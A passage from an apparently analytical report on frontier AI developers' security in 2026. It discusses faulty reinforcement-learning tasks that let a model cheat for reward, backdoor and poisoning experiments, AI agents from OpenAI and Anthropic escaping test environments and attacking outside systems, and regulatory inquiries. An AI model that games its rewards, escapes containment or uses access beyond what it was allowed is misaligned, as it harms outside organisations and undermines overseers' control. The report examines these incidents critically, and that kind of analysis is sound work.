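As with Hugging Face's search for changed files, the lack of confirmed cases means little if tampering is unlikely to be discovered. The real chance of discovery is unknown, but if it were 10% for each case and tampering had happened at five companies, there would still be a 59% chance that none of the cases had been discovered.

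Accidental faults could also hide deliberate ones. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes problems with the company's reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks that reward a model for good results. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped all changes to these environments for about a month and found faults in more than 10% of those it was using. Some tasks were broken, and others let the model earn rewards by cheating. Human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms.

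Anthropic blames the faulty tasks on its own rapid growth, and nothing suggests sabotage. But if one task in ten is faulty, one broken by a saboteur would not stand out. Anthropic can sometimes catch unwanted changes quickly. In February, it noticed that Mythos Preview was learning to game its rewards during training, so it rolled training back three days and changed the tasks, but a backdoor would not have given it that kind of warning.

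The 250-document study and Paxton-Fear's backdoored model were experiments, so they show what is possible, but not what criminals want to do. The attacks on LiteLLM and Fireworks show that criminals already consider keys and data worth copying. The LiteLLM and Cursor attackers also changed software that users then installed, but nobody has found that they changed a model.

The incidents involving OpenAI's agents and Claude were unplanned, and they were not crimes in the usual sense, because nobody at either company meant to attack an outside organisation. The lack of intent matters for blame and for the law, but less for security, because a thief could also use a connection that a model can use by accident.

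Most of the incidents happened at suppliers or partners. The exceptions were both at OpenAI, where an intruder got into the company's forum and its own agents took over the package server. Neither incident is known to have exposed weights. The incidents therefore provide a lot of evidence about the security of suppliers and partners, but much less about the systems where leading developers keep their best models.

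### What developers promise

Developers promise a good deal about security, mostly in general terms. Anthropic lists preventing the theft, sabotage or manipulation of its models among its main goals in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, and says it needs to improve "quickly and dramatically". OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, lists access controls, hardened infrastructure, limits on outgoing data and monitoring. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice agree to provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity", including multi-factor authentication and restrictions on shared accounts, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

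An outsider can't tell from these lists which attackers would fail. RAND's levels are more useful for this because each one specifies an attacker. xAI did specify one in its 2025 risk framework, where it claimed its security could stop a motivated attacker outside government from stealing critical information about its models. But it published no test results that would let a reader check this.

Anthropic gives one of the most detailed accounts of recent security improvements. Starting in April 2026, it reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, and required internal services to prove their identity to each other before communicating. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and also reassigned some researchers. Each team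 had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

These are sensible measures, and moving so many people suggests that Anthropic was serious. But it did not publish the criteria or say how many accounts still have access. Its description would fit a cut from 1,000 accounts to 900 or to 20, and a cut to 20 would make theft far harder.

Anthropic also admits that this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. It had relied largely on one layer of defence, a correctly configured test environment. It now asks outside testers to confirm before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, to state what the model may and may not touch, and to monitor each run live. METR was due to review the July incidents independently. Readers can learn more from such a review than from another company post, though it would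 cover the incidents rather than every system that holds weights.

A developer may also be wrong about its own safeguards. Anthropic introduced filters to block help with biological weapons in May 2025, but The Next Web reports that they did not run on its contractors' chats until April 2026. About 133 million chats took place without them. Nobody outside the company seems to have noticed the gap before Anthropic disclosed it in its own risk report. Anthropic also concedes that its pre-release checks gave no warning of the behaviour its models showed in the July incidents.

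### An independent rating that leaves out weight security

Independent ratings would help if the raters had access to the information they needed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is one of the best known. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, and a panel of seven experts graded them. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and Meta got a D+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

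The Future of Life Institute's grades do not measure security. The institute says it cannot assess how well companies protect their model weights because they rarely publish that information. It also has to assume that the companies' official reports are true. Only five of the nine companies answered its questionnaire, and it stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

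The index covers other things well, such as whether a company publishes its safety tests and protects whistleblowers. But a company with a thorough safety framework and badly protected servers could get a better grade than a secretive company with excellent security. This makes the index an unreliable guide for choosing where to store confidential data.

### Questions from Brussels and audits to come

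Regulators can demand information that independent raters can't. The European Commission's AI Office gained formal powers over developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and used them for the first time later that month. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the office asked some leading developers about their cybersecurity and physical protection. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the main concern was how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release.

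The security inquiry is narrower than some coverage suggests. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) counts more than 30 companies, but Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that this group received questions about copyright and training data. The Commission has not named the developers that received the security questions. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission did not need to ask everyone because it had already been in close contact with some developers.

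The Commission can fine a company for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, so its answers should be more reliable than a blog post, but they are still the company's own description of its security. The Commission can also evaluate a model directly, though that would reveal little about who can copy the weights. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers only if those fail. This may get problems fixed sooner, but the public may never learn what the problems were.

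On 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their agents' escapes, including how many there had been and which had happened in Europe. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen says the companies report incidents, but the Commission still lacks an overall picture and has learned of some cases from the press. She adds that the companies do not always know what their agents are doing.

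Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expect the Commission to open formal proceedings in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission has confirmed only the requests for information. If it finds a violation, it can fine a company up to 3% of its annual sales.

The AI Act may not cover these escapes. It generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, and Hardwareluxx reports that legal experts think the exemption applies here. But a Commission official argues that the Act can apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. The developers would have a much weaker case for refusing to answer questions about how they protect models already on sale in Europe.

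Starting in 2028, an Illinois law, SB 315, will require audits. If auditors only check that a developer follows its own security plan, a developer with a modest plan can pass easily. Auditors would learn much more if they also tried to break in, though no audit can imitate a foreign intelligence service that has years to work.

Until then, the main American commitment to outside audits is a voluntary White House accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. It also covers internal controls. A company could ignore the accord without breaking any law, and the signatories can still choose how much of an auditor's report to publish.

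### Poor security or unusual openness

These cases may show that leading developers' security is too weak for what they hold. Their models would interest any intelligence service, yet contractors got into a restricted model, and one developer's staff let a test continue after an alarm. The reported security reviews that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's level 3 also suggest this.

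Alternatively, these companies may look worse because they tell the public more. A company that never reviewed its old test runs would have had no breaches to report. OpenAI did not have to publish its staff's mistaken decision of 27 June, and Anthropic could have kept quiet about the missing filters. According to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Commission officials say both companies told them about the July incidents before announcing them.

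This second reading is partly true, but it gives the developers too much credit. OpenAI discovered its part in the attack after Hugging Face had already announced it, and Anthropic looked for its own incidents only after OpenAI's announcement. Journalists revealed both the misuse of Mythos Preview and the intrusion into OpenAI's forum. The claim that AI companies disclose more than other industries is plausible but untested, because none of the evidence compares their disclosures with those of banks, hospitals or other software companies.

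Openness could explain why so many incidents are public, but not why some went unnoticed for weeks or months. The incidents are therefore better read as evidence that the developers' security is weak. Other industries may be no better, but that does not make a model's weights harder to steal.

Developers are better not ranked by their number of known incidents, because the one with the fewest may simply be the one that reports the least. Anthropic appears in the table twice, while xAI and DeepSeek do not appear at all. xAI and DeepSeek both got an F from the Future of Life Institute, and neither answered its latest questionnaire.
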